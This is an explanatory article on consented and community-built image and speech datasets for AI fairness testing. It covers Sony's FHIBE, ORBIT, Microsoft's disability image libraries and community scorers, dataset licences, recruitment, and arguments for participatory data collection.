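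Most other dataset builders have to go through vendors, companies that recruit crowd workers to photograph themselves. Xiang has received quotes as high as $40 per image. The pictures also tend to look staged, since workers usually take exactly the shots they need, such as one indoors, one outdoors and one holding an object. Consent forms have to follow local law, so the pictures often come from a single country, which limits the variety of people, backgrounds and objects.

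Balancing the images across groups and conditions makes these datasets harder to collect. Xiang gives an example with three gender categories, three age groups, five ancestry groups, five types of scene, three camera angles and two kinds of lighting. These make 1,350 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 images would have about seven for each.

Stock photographs are easier to buy, and the people in them may have been paid. In the 2024 essay, however, Xiang doubts many of them could have foreseen that their pictures would be used to train AI. Stock photographs also have flattering light and conventionally attractive subjects, so models trained on them can perform poorly on pictures of ordinary people in ordinary rooms.

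### How Sony built FHIBE

The most thorough attempt to follow this advice is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI published in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, who come from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. The project took three years, although its leaders had expected it to be fairly easy because they were only doing what they and other ethicists had been recommending.

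Most of the detail comes from *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Sony considered ten vendors, gave six a trial and hired four. The vendors recruited adults, who had to read about the project and sign a consent form before taking part. Vendors had to tell participants that Sony would publish their pictures and that strangers might misuse the pictures, for example to make deepfakes. They also had to pay each participant at least the minimum wage of the country where that person lived. This is more than many crowd workers get, though it means the same work earned much less in some countries than in others.

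Participants could submit pictures they had already taken if the camera model dated from 2011 or later and they had not used filters. This probably made the collection look less staged than if every picture had been taken specifically for it.

Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry, nationality and skin tone, and details such as their hairstyle and what they were doing in the picture. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang explains that Sony asked for pronouns instead of sex or gender identity because people commonly share them in public. Participants could answer "prefer not to say" to several sensitive questions. Sony accepts the answers as given because it cannot verify most of them.

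Annotators then marked body parts and outlined people and faces. The project involved 296 annotators and 184 quality checkers, and Sony hired more specialists to inspect what the vendors delivered. Bystanders had not given consent, so the team used an image generator to paint them out, along with licence plates, names and other identifying text. Reviewers checked the results.

A dishonest participant might still have submitted a stranger's picture from the web. Sony ran reverse image searches to catch this, but Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that such searches are unreliable for people. Somebody who appears in their own pictures and in another participant's may also have two identity numbers, so a face recognition model that correctly matched their pictures would seem to have made a mistake. Hutiri and Hoag therefore advise leaving pictures of two people out of face matching tests.

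Vendors also tended to meet diversity targets one at a time. In Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), the researcher Julienne LaChance recalls early deliveries with varied skin tones in which only white people were swimming or doing yoga, while everyone else was just standing. Google researchers found the same association bias in web data, so paying people for pictures does not prevent it, although Sony, unlike users of web data, could ask its vendors for better ones.

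### Who is missing from FHIBE

Hutiri and Hoag call the dataset demographically balanced, but they report that it contains too many young people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people and people with lighter skin. Extra pictures of groups that other datasets underrepresent do little harm in a test set, but the shortage of older people makes scores for that group less certain.

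FHIBE deliberately excludes children because Sony considered their consent too complicated, so nobody can use it to check whether a car's cameras detect children. It also excludes residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and four US states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington) that together hold more than a quarter of the US population. The datasheet does not explain the choice of states, but Illinois, Texas and Washington all have laws on biometric data and California has a broad privacy law. If those laws were the reason, the dataset left people out because they had strong legal protection, which it was designed to respect.

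Language was another barrier. All the project materials were in English, and recruits had to answer at least two of three multiple-choice questions correctly in an English test. The test served informed consent, which requires understanding the form, but it meant that the participants from 81 countries or regions all read English. In many places, people who read English are likely to be richer and better educated than their neighbours. Translating the materials would have been fairer but more expensive.

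Protecting privacy limited the dataset's usefulness too. Participants could say whether they had a disability or were pregnant, but Sony publishes the answers only as totals for the whole dataset, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a model fails to detect people who use wheelchairs.

The dataset is also small for the comparisons its makers intend. Sony originally aimed for equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, which would be about 40 people and 206 pictures per group. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error would then be between about 5 points, if every picture were independent, and about 12 points, if the model got all of each person's pictures right or all of them wrong. Sony also describes 1,234 finer groups that take context into account, with an average of fewer than two people per group. Comparisons at that level can only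 suggest where to look for a problem.

### Taking consent back

Participants can withdraw some or all of their data from FHIBE at any time and keep the money. Sony commits to handling requests within 30 days. It then removes the pictures, replaces them, releases a new version and emails everyone who has downloaded the dataset to tell them to delete the old one. Sony can contact these users because they have to register and give their name, organisation and purpose. It will not keep any individual's data for more than 20 years.

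The arrangement addresses the main weakness that Peng and colleagues identified, since Sony knows who has the data and the terms of use require those people to delete it. But Sony does not track what they do with it, so it relies on them to comply. Withdrawal also does not affect software or publications that others have already produced with a participant's pictures, as stated in the consent form.

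Some of the engineers worried that so many people would withdraw that little of the dataset would be left. A smaller risk is that researchers will compare scores from different versions of the dataset. If a model's accuracy rises by half a point after a dataset update, the change may be due to the different pictures. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting which version they used and retesting older models on the current one, though they can no longer test models on the deleted pictures.

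### What FHIBE has revealed

Sony's team tested models that detect people and faces, match faces and locate parts of the body. According to *FHIBE*, a post by the project's leader, the models tended to work better for younger people and those with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task. This variation is a reason to test each product rather than assume they all share the same weakness.

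Sony also tested two general-purpose vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP-2. CLIP sometimes got people's gender wrong because of their hairstyle. BLIP-2 disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with crime. Sony's accounts differ on which model disproportionately linked people of African ancestry to rural settings. The project leader named BLIP-2 in a post, while Sony AI named CLIP and said the problem also affected people of Asian ancestry.

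An ordinary accuracy benchmark would probably miss such errors. To see that a model wrongly places people in the countryside, a tester needs to know their ancestry and where the picture was taken, and FHIBE records both. But the two models are more than three years old, so the results do not show how current models behave.

According to Nature Asia, the FHIBE team compared its dataset with 27 existing datasets of people and concluded that FHIBE sets a higher standard for consent and diversity and has more self-reported information. The team was judging its own work by criteria that some of its members had helped write, but the conclusion on consent is credible because most of the field's datasets came from web scraping.

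There is less evidence that FHIBE has improved any product. Xiang told AIhub in December 2025 that several teams inside Sony had used it to check their models for bias and that many institutions had downloaded it. Neither fact shows that anyone went on to fix a model.

The terms of use also restrict who can benefit. Researchers may not use FHIBE to evaluate tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition or detecting suspicious behaviour, or certain high-risk systems in education, work and immigration. Participants may well welcome this, since their pictures will not help improve police surveillance. But errors in these systems can put someone in jail, and auditors will have to keep testing them with mugshots or other pictures taken without consent.

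Another clause forbids inferring the gender or race of the people shown, to stop anyone from building race or gender classifiers. Read strictly, it could also prevent outsiders from repeating Sony's test of how CLIP assigns gender, so clearer wording would help.

### Cheaper and larger alternatives

Meta released a dataset similar to FHIBE, Casual Conversations, in 2021. It contains videos of paid participants in the United States who gave their own age and gender. Annotators judged their skin type. When Meta used the dataset to test the winning entries in a deepfake detection competition, most performed worse on some groups, such as people with darker skin. A second version followed in 2023, with participants from seven countries and more self-reported details.

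GeoDE's builders paid people around the world to photograph household objects and other everyday things, and asked for pictures without identifiable people. The Google and DataComp researchers found that worldwide training data improved accuracy on several test sets, including GeoDE.

| | Size | People shown | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 10,318 photographs | 1,981 | 81 countries or regions |
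| Casual Conversations | about 45,000 videos | 3,011 | United States |
| Casual Conversations, version 2 | 26,467 videos | 5,567 | 7 countries |
| GeoDE | 61,940 photographs | none intended | 6 world regions |

The second version of Casual Conversations has nearly three times as many participants as FHIBE but covers less than a tenth as many countries. It therefore gives more reliable scores for each country it covers, but none for most of the world. Its videos mostly show people talking to a camera, which suits tests of face and speech software better than tests of whether a model can detect someone running.

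GeoDE avoids most of the privacy conflict because photographs of objects such as stoves require no record of anyone's ancestry. It can show whether a model recognises stoves less well in Africa than in Europe, but not how models treat people. Its six regions are also too broad to separate rich households from poor ones.

FHIBE's pictures cost about $308,500 to collect, or $30 each. Quality control, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000, which brings the total to $74 per picture or $383 per person. The total excludes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Much of the money went on detailed annotation and checking, which a scraped dataset of the same quality would also need, so $74 is not the price of consent alone. A second project of this kind should cost less, because other builders can reuse Sony's consent process and specifications.

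### Testing or training

A test set of a few thousand pictures can reveal a large accuracy gap, but training usually takes far more pictures. The next table shows what some datasets in this field would cost at FHIBE's collection price of $30 per picture, excluding fixed costs.

| Number of pictures | Example | Cost at $30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,318 | FHIBE | $0.3 million |
| 1.28 million | ImageNet's competition training set | $38 million |
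| 155 million | Japanese web pictures and captions | $4.7 billion |
| 100 billion | Google's largest collection | $3 trillion |

Real costs would be lower, because builders could annotate less and many training pictures need not show people. At 30 cents a picture, Google's collection would still cost $30 billion, while ImageNet's competition set would cost about $400,000, less than Sony spent on FHIBE. A large company or a group of universities could therefore fund a consented dataset the size of ImageNet, but not one the size of the biggest web collections.

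Training a model for a narrow task can be compatible with consent. Apple used more than a billion images to develop Face ID, which unlocks its phones, and says that these included pictures from studies whose participants gave informed consent. Apple has not published the images, so outsiders cannot check how many came from those studies. Few other organisations could afford such a project, and Xiang warns that strict consent requirements may favour companies that are rich or already hold their users' pictures.

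Small datasets can also help during training when they supplement scraped data. GeoDE reports that adding its pictures to a model's training data improved the model's performance, despite the dataset's modest size. This fits the budget example, in which the first pictures of a neglected group do the most good. A developer could train on scraped pictures and then spend a limited budget on consented pictures of the people the model serves worst. The model's results would be fairer, but most of the people whose pictures it was trained on would still not have been asked for consent.

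FHIBE's terms forbid training, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias, because Sony was worried that others would use the demographic labels to train classifiers of race or gender. As with FACET, the ban also keeps the test valid, but a developer who finds a gap has to look elsewhere for pictures to fix it.

Using generated pictures of people who do not exist may not avoid the need for consent, since the generators have usually been trained on scraped pictures. Xiang grants that generated pictures reduce the legal problems but compares making them to asking an artist to draw all of humanity. The artist might vary the skin tones but still give everyone a similar body and a middle-class American home.

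Xiang hopes that researchers will learn to train good models on less data and to collect more data ethically, until ethically collected datasets are large enough to train good models. Google's experiment with 100 billion image-text pairs gives mixed support for this, because the extra data mainly helped with rare languages and less familiar places, which a smaller dataset would have to cover deliberately.

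### The law on images of people

In the United States, the most important law for dataset builders is still the Illinois act of 2008. It requires private companies to inform people and get their written consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, and it lets individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that suggested whom to tag in users' photographs. In August 2024, Illinois kept the consent requirement but limited the potential damages by counting repeated collection of the same data from the same person in the same way as one violation.

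The Diversity in Faces rulings narrow the law's reach further, because a company can defend itself by showing that it handled the data in another state. Whether the law protects someone in Illinois whose picture is in a dataset may therefore depend on where a researcher downloaded the dataset.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. The European Commission's guidelines exempt collections used only to train or test models without identifying anyone. Most scraped image datasets fall under that exemption, but the EU's general data protection law still applies to them.

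The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many uses of biometrics, to train and test them on data that is sufficiently representative of the people concerned and as free of errors as possible. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. In exceptional cases, they may process sensitive details such as ethnicity to find these biases, provided that other data would not be enough and that they delete the details afterwards. This exception is meant to settle the conflict between privacy and representation, and it allows more than the Illinois law does.

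These data rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as biometrics. It also proposed letting developers use sensitive details to find bias in other AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The second change would help auditors of ordinary products such as camera autofocus, which can fail on some groups but isn't necessarily high-risk. Critics of scraping may like it less, because more companies could handle such details without necessarily asking the people concerned.

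Xiang argues that even with such rules, the law protects people better against being seen than against being mis-seen. Under some privacy laws, using a person's picture without consent is a harm in itself. A system that repeatedly fails to recognise someone is usually unlawful only if it causes a further harm that the law already covers, such as a wrongful arrest or discrimination in hiring. People have no claim if the system just fails to recognise their face when they try to enter their office or pay for coffee.

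Xiang therefore considers a right not to be disproportionately mis-seen. This right would give companies a reason to test their products on people they might otherwise ignore. But to enforce it, a court would need accuracy scores for each group, and somebody would have to persuade members of those groups to provide their pictures and personal details.

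## Datasets made with the communities they depict

Sony had decided what FHIBE was for before the people photographed could accept or decline its plan. In a few other projects, members of an affected community made some of the decisions themselves. They filmed the objects they wanted a model to recognise, chose categories, judged which results were good or ruled out certain uses. Their decisions clearly changed the datasets, but it is much less certain that they improved any model, because few projects have compared their dataset with one made without the community.

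### Videos filmed by blind people

Sighted photographers usually centre an object and keep it in focus. Someone who cannot see the screen may cut the object off or blur it, and a model trained on tidy photographs may then fail. VizWiz, a collection of pictures with questions that blind people asked about them, includes many pictures with these flaws. *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) reports that the collection has 31,173 phone pictures from 11,045 blind and low-vision people. But VizWiz has no object labels, so researchers cannot use it directly to train a model that names objects.

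The ORBIT dataset supports a "teachable" recogniser, a phone app that learns to find a person's own keys or white cane from a few short videos. Specialists in machine learning, accessibility and human-computer interaction designed the task, and Microsoft funded the work. Blind and low-vision collectors filmed and labelled their own objects. Based on studies with users, the team asked for videos instead of photographs, reasoning that a video is more likely to capture the object and takes less effort than repeated attempts at a photograph.

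The dataset has 3,822 videos of 486 objects from 77 collectors. The researchers left out videos from another 20 people, about a fifth of all contributors, because the videos did not meet the benchmark's format requirements, such as having each object filmed both alone and among other things. The researchers therefore made the final decision about what to include.

Involving users also changed the scoring. A model learns one person's objects from videos of each object alone, then has to name them in that person's cluttered videos. The main measure is:

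frame accuracy = frames in which the model names the object correctly ÷ all frames in the video

A second measure is how much of the video passes before the first correct answer. For the quickest methods this was about 15%, or two seconds of a typical 15-second clip, a delay that matters to someone holding out a phone. Frame accuracy on the cluttered videos was only 50% to 54%. The main figure is still an average over videos, but because every video belongs to a known user, the team could also see the accuracy for each user. With one method, it was as low as 25% for some users.

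Massiceti and colleagues also made a rare measured comparison between ORBIT and data collected without blind people. They trained four methods on ORBIT and on Meta-Dataset, which combines ten existing image datasets, then tested the methods on ORBIT's simpler videos of single objects.

| Method | Frame accuracy, trained on ORBIT | Frame accuracy, trained on Meta-Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoNets | 65.2% | 59.0% |
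| CNAPs | 66.2% | 51.9% |
| MAML | 70.6% | 42.6% |
| FineTuner | 69.5% | 61.0% |

Training on ORBIT raised accuracy by 6 to 28 points. Some of this gain comes from the similarity between ORBIT's training and test videos, which were collected with the same app and instructions, since a model usually does best on data that resembles its training set. Asking sighted people to film similar objects with the same app would better isolate the effect of blind people's involvement.

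Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues (2021), in *Disability-first Dataset Creation*, draw lessons from making ORBIT and argue that datasets for assistive technology must include the disabled people the technology is meant to serve. All eight worked on ORBIT, so this is not an outside evaluation, but other researchers have found the videos useful. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) tested general-purpose models on 1,069 clips from 51 of the participants, showing ordinary items such as wallets and assistive ones such as Braille displays and liquid level indicators.

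### Categories and labels from inside a community

ORBIT's collectors included a liquid level indicator in the dataset because they owned one. Few people without a visual impairment would think to include it. *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals’ Navigation* (Islam, Kabir and colleagues, 2024) takes a related approach to walking outdoors. The dataset pairs 21 videos of blind and low-vision people finding their way with a list of 90 objects that matter to them.

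The MaRVL dataset extends community participation to language and culture. Native speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Chinese chose its concepts and pictures, whereas ImageNet's categories came from an English dictionary database. The researchers still set the task, which is to decide whether a sentence about a pair of pictures is true.

The choice of concepts can affect which model appears better. In Google DeepMind's comparison, the English-only model did better on ImageNet, and the model trained on translated worldwide data did better on MaRVL. But the worldwide model also did better on GeoDE, for which researchers specified the objects, so where the pictures came from may explain the reversal better than who chose the concepts.

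In sign language research, the main dispute is over who decides the task and the labels. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people recorded ASL Citizen, a dataset of American Sign Language. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of data collection with a community. Deaf researchers have criticised other work in the field because hearing people who do not sign often decide what to build and how to label the data. If those labels are wrong, a model can score well by repeating mistakes that any fluent signer would notice. Having Deaf people in the videos does not prevent this unless they can also correct the labels.

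### Three organisations define good representation

A generated picture can contain everything the user asked for and still demean the person it shows. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on focus groups in which 25 disabled people looked at pictures generated by existing models and repeatedly found stereotypes of disability. A project led by Microsoft researchers instead asked three disability organisations to define good pictures of their members, so that the definition could be used to judge image generators.

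*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Microsoft chose both the task and the disabilities. It Chose dwarfism and blindness after an internal review of 662 prompts found that a generator did especially badly on them. Each participating organisation was funded under contract for three to four months and agreed to curate 400 annotated photographs, called a community library, and release them publicly. The organisations could set conditions on access, but because they had agreed to publication, they could not simply decide at the end to keep the photographs private.

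Each organisation had a project lead who worked on the library three days a week, consulted members and had the final say over its contents. Two of the three leads had the disability in question.

| | Visual impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | over 3,000 learners | over 600 members | over 7,500 members |
| Consulted about the themes | 16 people at a workshop | 57 people in interviews | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs |
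| Absent | rural members, children | older members | LGBTQ members, two office-holders |
| Effect on the themes | high | medium | low |

The organisation that consulted only its own officials changed its themes least. With only three cases, this could be a coincidence, but officials who share a lead's outlook are less likely to challenge it.

The clearest change came from fieldwork in Kenya. Urban members at the workshop worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, and the lead had assumed that visually impaired people did not farm. Visits to the countryside showed that many did, so the lead added farming as a category. It had only 13 pictures, fewer than the 20 or so the researchers wanted in each category. They had asked for balanced categories because balance makes models easier to train and compare, but they relaxed the rule when organisations could not find enough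 pictures or needed more for a varied subject such as work.

The leads also changed what counted as a good picture of a given subject. The Kenyan organisation for visually impaired people required photographs of Braille devices to show the person's hands on the device in the right position, preferably in a classroom with sighted pupils. The US lead recropped a picture of entertainers with dwarfism to include the audience, who were also members, because the original might have looked like people being exploited for amusement.

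The organisations chose their own vocabulary. The Kenyan group preferred "people of short stature" and the US group "people with dwarfism". Adults in the US organisation donated photographs of themselves as children, which avoided the need for a guardian's consent.

Inside knowledge of a community did not guarantee consistent annotation. When the researchers first asked leads to mark important things in each picture, the leads were unsure what a model needed and marked items such as a wall clock. The researchers then told them to mark no more than five people, animals or objects that mattered to the community. Even so, a footstool might have a label in one picture and none in the next.

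All three leads said they were very satisfied with how their library represented their community, and the US lead called the chance to decide "life changing". This is good evidence that they valued the work, but it does not show that a model trained or tested on the libraries would serve members of their communities better.

### Turning a library into a score

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), published in November, goes a step further. It uses the libraries to build a "community scorer", a model that predicts how an organisation would rate a generated picture. The researchers made a separate scorer for each organisation, in four steps:

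1. They drew 100 picture descriptions from the library, spread evenly over its themes. GPT-4o had written these descriptions from the photographs and from the lead's explanation of why each one was good. The researchers added the lead's labels and the country.
2. Three image generators, from Google, OpenAI and Stability AI, each made a picture from every description, which gave about 300 pictures.
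3. The lead rated each picture from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).
4. The researchers trained Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model that handles images and text, to predict the ratings. They used 70% of the pictures for training and the rest to pick the best version.

They asked for one overall rating because the leads had struggled in early trials with finer judgements, such as whether a picture that made an adult look like a child was worse than one that left out the disability.

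To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 simpler prompts for each organisation, such as "a blind person cooking", and had the leads rate 90 to 120 new pictures. They then compared the order in which each scorer and each lead ranked the pictures, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. Leaving aside tied ratings, it is:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

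Perfect agreement gives 1 and random ranking gives about 0. The table compares the community scorers with five existing scores and with Phi-4 before it had learned from any ratings.

| Agreement with the lead (τ) | Visual impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between picture and prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 (general human preferences) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
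| LLaVAScore (match, judged by a multimodal model) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| VQ2 (match, checked with questions) | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE (cultural relevance) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 without community ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A τ of 0.50 means that the scorer and the lead order about 75 of every 100 pairs the same way. A τ of 0.22 means they agree on about 61, compared with 50 for guessing.

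The standard scores did badly partly because most of them measure whether a picture matches its prompt. Thieme and colleagues describe a generated picture that showed a person of short stature standing on a stool at a blackboard, as the prompt requested. The Kenyan lead rated it "bad" because the person looked like a child in uniform and the stool lacked the extra step that would make it safe, but a score that checks for a stool would count it as a match.

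The community scorers had the highest agreement in every column, and they were clearly better than Phi-4 without ratings for all three organisations. They led LLaVAScore, the strongest existing score overall, by 0.07 to 0.16, but none of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The tests therefore do not fully support the paper's summary that the scorers align "significantly better" than other widely used measures.

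The researchers also tried using the scorers as filters, keeping only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. Phi-4 without ratings kept 95% to 100% of pictures, whether good or bad. The community scorers kept 69% to 90% of the pictures that leads had rated good and 20% to 50% of those they had rated bad. If a generator made 100 good and 100 bad pictures, and the filter kept 80 of the good ones and 35 of the bad ones, the share of good pictures would rise from 50% to 70%. This is a useful improvement for the people shown, but users would still see many bad pictures and lose some good ones.

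### Where the scorers fall short

The scorer worked least well for the organisation of visually impaired people. It reached 0.24 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, compared with 0.46 for the Kenyan short stature group and 0.44 for the US group. Six months after the first round, the lead rated some of the pictures again and agreed with the earlier ratings at 0.54. Variation in the ratings therefore explains part of the difficulty, but the scorer was still well below 0.54. Several of the second ratings were stricter because the lead had now noticed a blindfold or an implausible use of a cane.

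Nobody else in any of the communities rated the pictures, so the scorers predict the preferences of three individuals. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that the leads had earned the authority to speak for others through months of consultation, and that a lead who knows the community is a better judge than anonymous crowd workers. This argument is reasonable for the themes, because members had discussed them, but weaker for the hundreds of individual ratings, which members had not discussed. If a second member had rated even 50 of the same pictures, the study could have shown how far others shared the lead's taste. In addition, members with no sight cannot check the ratings by looking at the pictures.

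The study also leaves open how much the libraries contributed. The scorers learned from ratings of generated pictures, and the 400 photographs influenced them only through the descriptions. The researchers did not compare these scorers with ones trained on ratings of pictures from ordinary prompts. That comparison would be useful to an organisation with little money, because rating 300 pictures takes far less time than collecting and annotating 400 photographs. The number of ratings also seems to matter, since one community supplied fewer than 300 and its scorer was unreliable.

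Another useful test would be to apply the US scorer to the Kenyan group's pictures of people of short stature, and the Kenyan scorer to the US group's. If each scorer predicted the other lead's ratings as well as its own lead's, it would have learned mostly about general faults, such as distorted bodies, rather than a particular community's preferences. The two groups used the same 40 test prompts, most of which included the word "dwarfism", although the Kenyan organisation had chosen a different term for its own library.

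Some failures result from how the researchers protected the leads. They removed pictures with sexual or violent content or malformed bodies before anyone rated them, and tried to replace those that erased the disability or gave a person with dwarfism a beard and pointed ears. This spared the leads from looking at insulting pictures, but the scorers may not recognise the worst ones. The researchers therefore advise against using the scorers to detect extreme harm.

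A scorer also rates one picture at a time, so a generator could get high ratings by repeatedly producing the same approved classroom scene. That would defeat the leads' efforts to show farmers, DJs and politicians. The training and test pictures came from the same three generators, so the scorers may miss mistakes that newer generators make.

### Uses the communities ruled out

The photographs show identifiable people, including children, so the organisations had to decide who could use them. Choksi and colleagues helped the same three leads write licences through interviews, a class on copyright and a worksheet of clauses to accept, reject or rewrite. All three started from a Creative Commons licence that requires users to give credit and to share adaptations on the same terms.

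The worksheet listed five suggested bans: defamation, pornography, surveillance, claiming exclusive ownership of adapted works, and using the pictures without credit. The Kenyan organisation for visually impaired people adopted all five and prohibited changing the pictures, because people had turned photographs of disabled people into jokes online. The Kenyan organisation for people of short stature added bans on stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling and identifying the people shown.

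The US organisation's licence forbids any pharmaceutical use, including medical research, and any use in entertainment, such as wrestling or circus acts. Members had long refused requests to use their pictures to market treatments for dwarfism, because they did not think they needed to be changed. An outside researcher might well have listed medical research as a benefit of such a dataset, so the pharmaceutical restriction would have been the hardest to predict without asking.

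The licences may not work well. The leads started from a standard Creative Commons text that allows anyone to adapt the pictures and use them commercially. A ban on changes contradicts that text, as does the ban on for-profit users that the US organisation also included, and a court might have to decide which part applies. The ban on for-profit users would exclude Microsoft, which paid for the dataset, unless it had separate permission.

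Small charities also have few ways to find out whether anyone has broken the terms. One lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would behave, and who would do the monitoring. Choksi and colleagues accept that a licence cannot provide monitoring or money for enforcement. The organisations can control who downloads the photographs from Hugging Face, which may prevent more misuse than the licence's wording. All of this evidence comes from what three people said and wrote while drafting their terms, and nobody has yet measured whether the restrictions change what developers do.

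### Who gets invited

Microsoft found the three organisations through its own contacts and an international charity. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined recruitment in 37 AI projects that involved the public or other affected people, and reports that this pattern is common. Researchers usually made the first approach, most often through organisations, social media, advertisements or formal events. They tended to recruit either future users of the system or people who would create and label its data.

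People less directly connected to a project were easier to leave out. One hospital project, for example, involved health workers but not the patients whose care the tool would affect. A vision project would do the same if it consulted the police officers who use a face recognition system but not the people it searches for. Some researchers made it easier to take part by holding meetings online or at flexible times. Many did not record how they had found participants.

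Kim and colleagues chose the projects to show a variety of methods, so their findings do not measure how common each practice is across the field. Most of the projects were in richer countries. The team also interviewed five researchers, all from their own professional networks, who said that their ability to involve people depended on working conditions and on relationships built over time. The team did not interview community members, who might explain quite differently why they accepted or refused an invitation.

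An open invitation does not solve the problem either. In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) looked for transgender and non-binary speakers in collections of recorded speech, including the second version of Casual Conversations, a Meta video dataset that researchers also use to test face software.

| Dataset | Speakers | How the builders found them | Openly transgender or non-binary |
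|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 94,911 | open call online | 0% |
| Casual Conversations, version 2 | about 5,567 | paid participants | 1.4% |
| EdAcc | 122 | crowdsourcing and personal contacts | 0.8% |
| MAGES | 14 | word of mouth and social media | 100% |

Anyone with a microphone could contribute to Common Voice, but the largest dataset had no openly transgender or non-binary speakers. EdAcc had one among 122. Some may have contributed without saying so, since being openly queer can expose people to discrimination. The form may also have put them off, because it made contributors choose between "male", "female", "transgender" and "non-binary", although a person can be more than one of these. Another dataset, Fairspeech, recruited some non-binary people, but its builders left them out because there were too few for reliable results.

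MAGES recruited speakers from within the community it depicts and let them describe their gender in their own words. Anyone who wants the recordings must first meet the lead researcher to explain why. Participants have more control than in any of the larger datasets, but 14 speakers are too few to show reliably whether a speech model works worse for people like them.

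## Arguments for and against community involvement

In the projects above, community members chose objects, categories and licence terms, but usually not the task itself. The difference matters because a good reason to ask people for labels may not justify giving them a veto.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, sort participation into three overlapping kinds:

- Improving performance: people label, clean or supply data for a system that somebody else has designed. The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures took part in this sense.
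- Improving the process: people give feedback that can change the design, for instance in workshops, but they cannot question whether the product should exist.
- Collective exploration: a community's needs set the agenda, and members can drop the project altogether.

Birhane and colleagues say that collective exploration is rare in AI, partly because it is slow and its benefits are hard to measure. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review that similarly found that most research in the area informs or consults people without sharing control with them.

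*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is more encouraging. Of 131 documented projects, 39 were community-led and only 6 were public consultations. But Mushkani left out projects whose participants had no documented way to influence decisions, and warns that the collection does not show how common each kind is. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects, but helped train the model in only 16.

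### What members know

One argument for involvement is that it makes datasets better:

1. Members of a community know things about their lives that outsiders miss.
2. Some of this knowledge affects how well a dataset serves them.
3. Dataset builders have no cheaper way to get it that works as well.
4. Builders should therefore involve members.

All three premises are empirical. There is good evidence that outsiders miss things, such as the liquid level indicators that blind people filmed for ORBIT. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes another example, which involves text. Tattle, an Indian civic technology organisation, invited social workers, journalists and others with experience of online abuse to help build a list of more than 650 slurs. The contributors pointed out that some slurs also demean sex work as a profession and suggested "profession"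 as a new category, which ImageNet's workers had no way to do.

It is much less certain that community members' knowledge makes models more accurate. A fair test would give two teams the same budget and have one work with community members throughout, while the other read the research and interviewed a few members. Researchers would then train a model on each team's dataset and test both models on pictures taken by other members. If the models did equally well, the accuracy argument would support a few good interviews but not shared control.

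Builders can collect good data but label it badly. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) discusses datasets built to serve a disabled community from the start, rather than adapted later from a general dataset. It finds that disabled people have supplied data for several such datasets, but that a critical gap remains in annotation.

Involving communities for their local knowledge also doesn't address what the finished system is for. Birhane and colleagues point out that computer vision systems used to target refugees harm them regardless of how well the systems perform. Local knowledge could make such a system better at finding refugees.

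### A say for people at risk

A different argument depends on fairness and would hold even if involvement did nothing for accuracy:

1. Dataset builders make choices that expose some people to serious risks.
2. People should have a say in choices that expose them to serious risks.
3. Involvement gives them that say.
4. Builders should therefore involve them.

The claim that people should have a say is moral, so no experiment can refute it. Birhane and colleagues trace its use in technology to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where researchers wanted workers to have more control over their workplaces. Large American companies adopted participatory design in the same period, but they did so to make better products at lower cost, and their approach did not require participants to benefit.

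How much risk people face is an empirical question, and it does not depend on whether they appear in the dataset. A stranger in the background of a holiday photograph in the dataset probably faces very little risk, while a person the police wrongly match to a suspect faces a great deal, even if no training set contains their picture. The argument from risk therefore supports involving the people a system will be used on, as well as the people in the pictures.

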